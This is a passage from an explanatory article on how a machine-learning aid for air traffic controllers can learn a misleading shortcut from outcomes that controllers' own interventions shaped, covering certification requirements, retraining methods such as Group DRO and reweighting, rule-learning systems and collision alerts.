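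Human oversight is a common element of these requirements. A controller can supervise a system only if she understands its outputs quickly enough to intervene. According to the case study, EASA asks for more explanation as a system takes on a larger role. But a person in charge may still accept a wrong score, as the experiments with radiologists showed.

Keane and colleagues, citing the FAA's 2024 roadmap for AI safety assurance and EASA's guidance, say that current certification can't accommodate systems that keep learning while in service. A retrained crossing tool would therefore need a new check, but it would still pass a check against the archive. The case study finds no established route in the UK for approving a learned agent that advises controllers on live traffic.

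None of the requirements that Keane and colleagues describe is a direct check on whether people's past actions changed the recorded outcomes. The crossing data could meet most of them, because the label "no loss of separation" is accurate, the records represent normal traffic, and the crossing lies inside the operating limits.

A careful assessor could still find the fault under the existing headings. Checking completeness involves stating which data are needed and why, which could reveal that the tool never received controllers' instructions. Relevance depends on the intended use. Outcomes recorded while controllers were working are relevant for forecasting next month's losses of separation, but not for deciding which pairs of aircraft a controller can ignore. It would be more reliable to ask explicitly who could have changed each outcome before it was recorded, and whether they will still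 do so when the tool is in use.

### Repairing the model

Repairing the crossing tool has to start with its labels. Engineers can replace the recorded outcomes with simulations of what would have happened without the controller's instruction, then retrain the tool. They could also stop predicting losses of separation directly. Bluebird's twin learns how aircraft fly and calculates the distance between them from the resulting paths, so a past controller's intervention is less likely to be mistaken for evidence that the original paths were safe.

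If the labels are right and the model relies on a bad cue, engineers have more options. *Balanced training* gives extra weight to cases in which the cue misleads. A stricter version, Group DRO, minimises the loss of whichever group does worst:

$$\min_\theta\ \max_g\ L_g(\theta)$$

Here $L_g$ is the average loss within group $g$. Engineers can also retrain only the network's last layer on balanced data, remove the cue from its activations, or penalise the network for responding to it.

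The gains can be large or modest. Switching off gender features raised the professor-and-nurse classifier's accuracy from 62% to 88%, while retraining the last layer of the tissue network raised its worst-group accuracy only from 9.2% to 23.0%. Delzer and Bender point out that researchers who propose such methods often tune them on data with many rare cases, which overstates how well the methods would do in practice. In some independent comparisons, ordinary training did as well or better.

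Balancing the training data makes the shortcut cue uninformative, but it also makes estimates much noisier. In the earlier calculation with two cues, the shortcut was wrong in 20 of 1,000 training cases. To balance the data, an engineer has to give those 20 cases as much total weight as the other 980. The best model then ignores the shortcut and scores 90% in both training and use, instead of 98% in training and 50% in use. Statisticians measure the added noise with the effective sample size, $(\sum w)^2/\sum w^2$, where $w$ is the weight of each case. Here it is about 78, so the 1,000 weighted cases give estimates about as precise as 78 equally weighted ones would.

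Removing one shortcut can also give another more influence. The system in the example could have a third cue, a second shortcut that matches the label in 95% of cases and has a weight of 2.94. With all three cues present, any two that agree can outweigh the other. If the engineer removes the first shortcut, the second determines every answer because its weight exceeds the core cue's 2.20.

| | Both shortcuts present | First shortcut removed |
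|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on ordinary test cases | 99.2% | 95.0% |
| Accuracy where only the second shortcut misleads | 88.2% | 0% |

This calculation doesn't measure how often this happens in real networks, but it shows why engineers should repeat the search for shortcuts after every repair, and not only check that the first one has gone. The tissue images, for example, contained both the hospitals' colours and a black bar that appeared only in healthy samples.

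Repairs that start from a model's mistakes would fail at the crossing. One method, Just Train Twice, trains a model, treats the cases it gets wrong as a neglected group, and gives them extra weight in a second round of training. The crossing tool's visible mistakes are the 91 recorded losses, 90 of which happened elsewhere. If each counted 20 times, the score would rise from 1% to about 17% elsewhere and from 0.1% to about 2% at the crossing, so the crossing would still look much safer even though it is more dangerous.

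Another approach is to learn rules that people can read. *World2Rules Learns Patterns of Unsafe Aircraft Behavior* (Lindahl, 2026) describes a Carnegie Mellon University system that learned from incident reports and two years of FAA data on aircraft movements at 42 airports. A neural network finds patterns in the data, and a second component turns them into logical rules, such as a rule that two aircraft must not occupy the same runway at once. A separate program predicts where aircraft will go, and World2Rules identifies the rule that a predicted movement would break.

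A controller who read the rule "pairs at this crossing are safe" could object to it, as the doctors did with the asthma rule. Incident reports also record some of what the tracks leave out. Lindahl describes a case in which a jet at New York's JFK airport kept moving towards a runway where another was landing, until a controller shouted for it to stop. The tracks alone would show only that the jet stopped. But crews and controllers seldom file a report when a routine instruction separates two aircraft several minutes before they would meet, so most of the controllers' work at the crossing would still be missing. Lindahl's article gives no figures for how accurate the rules are.

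### Safety nets after release

If a faulty tool enters service, other systems can catch some of the resulting conflicts. *Short-term conflict alert* is ground software that projects radar tracks a short way ahead and warns the controller when two aircraft are about to come too close. The onboard Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) tells pilots to climb or descend. Both use the aircraft's positions and movements rather than past outcomes at a location, so they don't share the crossing shortcut.

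Alerts come late. Suppose a controller trusts the tool about the two jets due to pass 2.8 miles apart, and an alert comes two minutes before they are closest. If she had ordered B to turn left 10 degrees at the start, the jets would have passed 8.0 miles apart. The same turn now gives 4.8 miles, just short of the 5-mile minimum, and she would need a turn of about 27 degrees to get 8.0. Without a turn, the jets come within 5 miles of each other about 22 seconds before their closest point. An alert after that can still help prevent a collision but not a loss of separation.

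Warnings can also fail to prevent an accident. Scientific American reports that controllers had warnings on their screens at least 20 seconds before an army helicopter and an airliner collided near Washington in January 2025, and that they tried to alert both aircraft. The collision killed 67 people. TCAS also gives false alarms when aircraft fly close together. Its planned successor, ACAS X, is meant to give fewer false alarms and can also direct aircraft sideways. Engineers have tested it in millions of simulated near misses.

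Alerts are useful evidence too, because they should be far more common than losses of separation. If they became more frequent at the crossing soon after the tool came into use, the provider would have a reason to investigate before anyone was hurt. The provider would have to store the alerts with the tracks. Otherwise, a climb that TCAS ordered would look like any other climb, and the archive would show only another pair that passed safely at the crossing.
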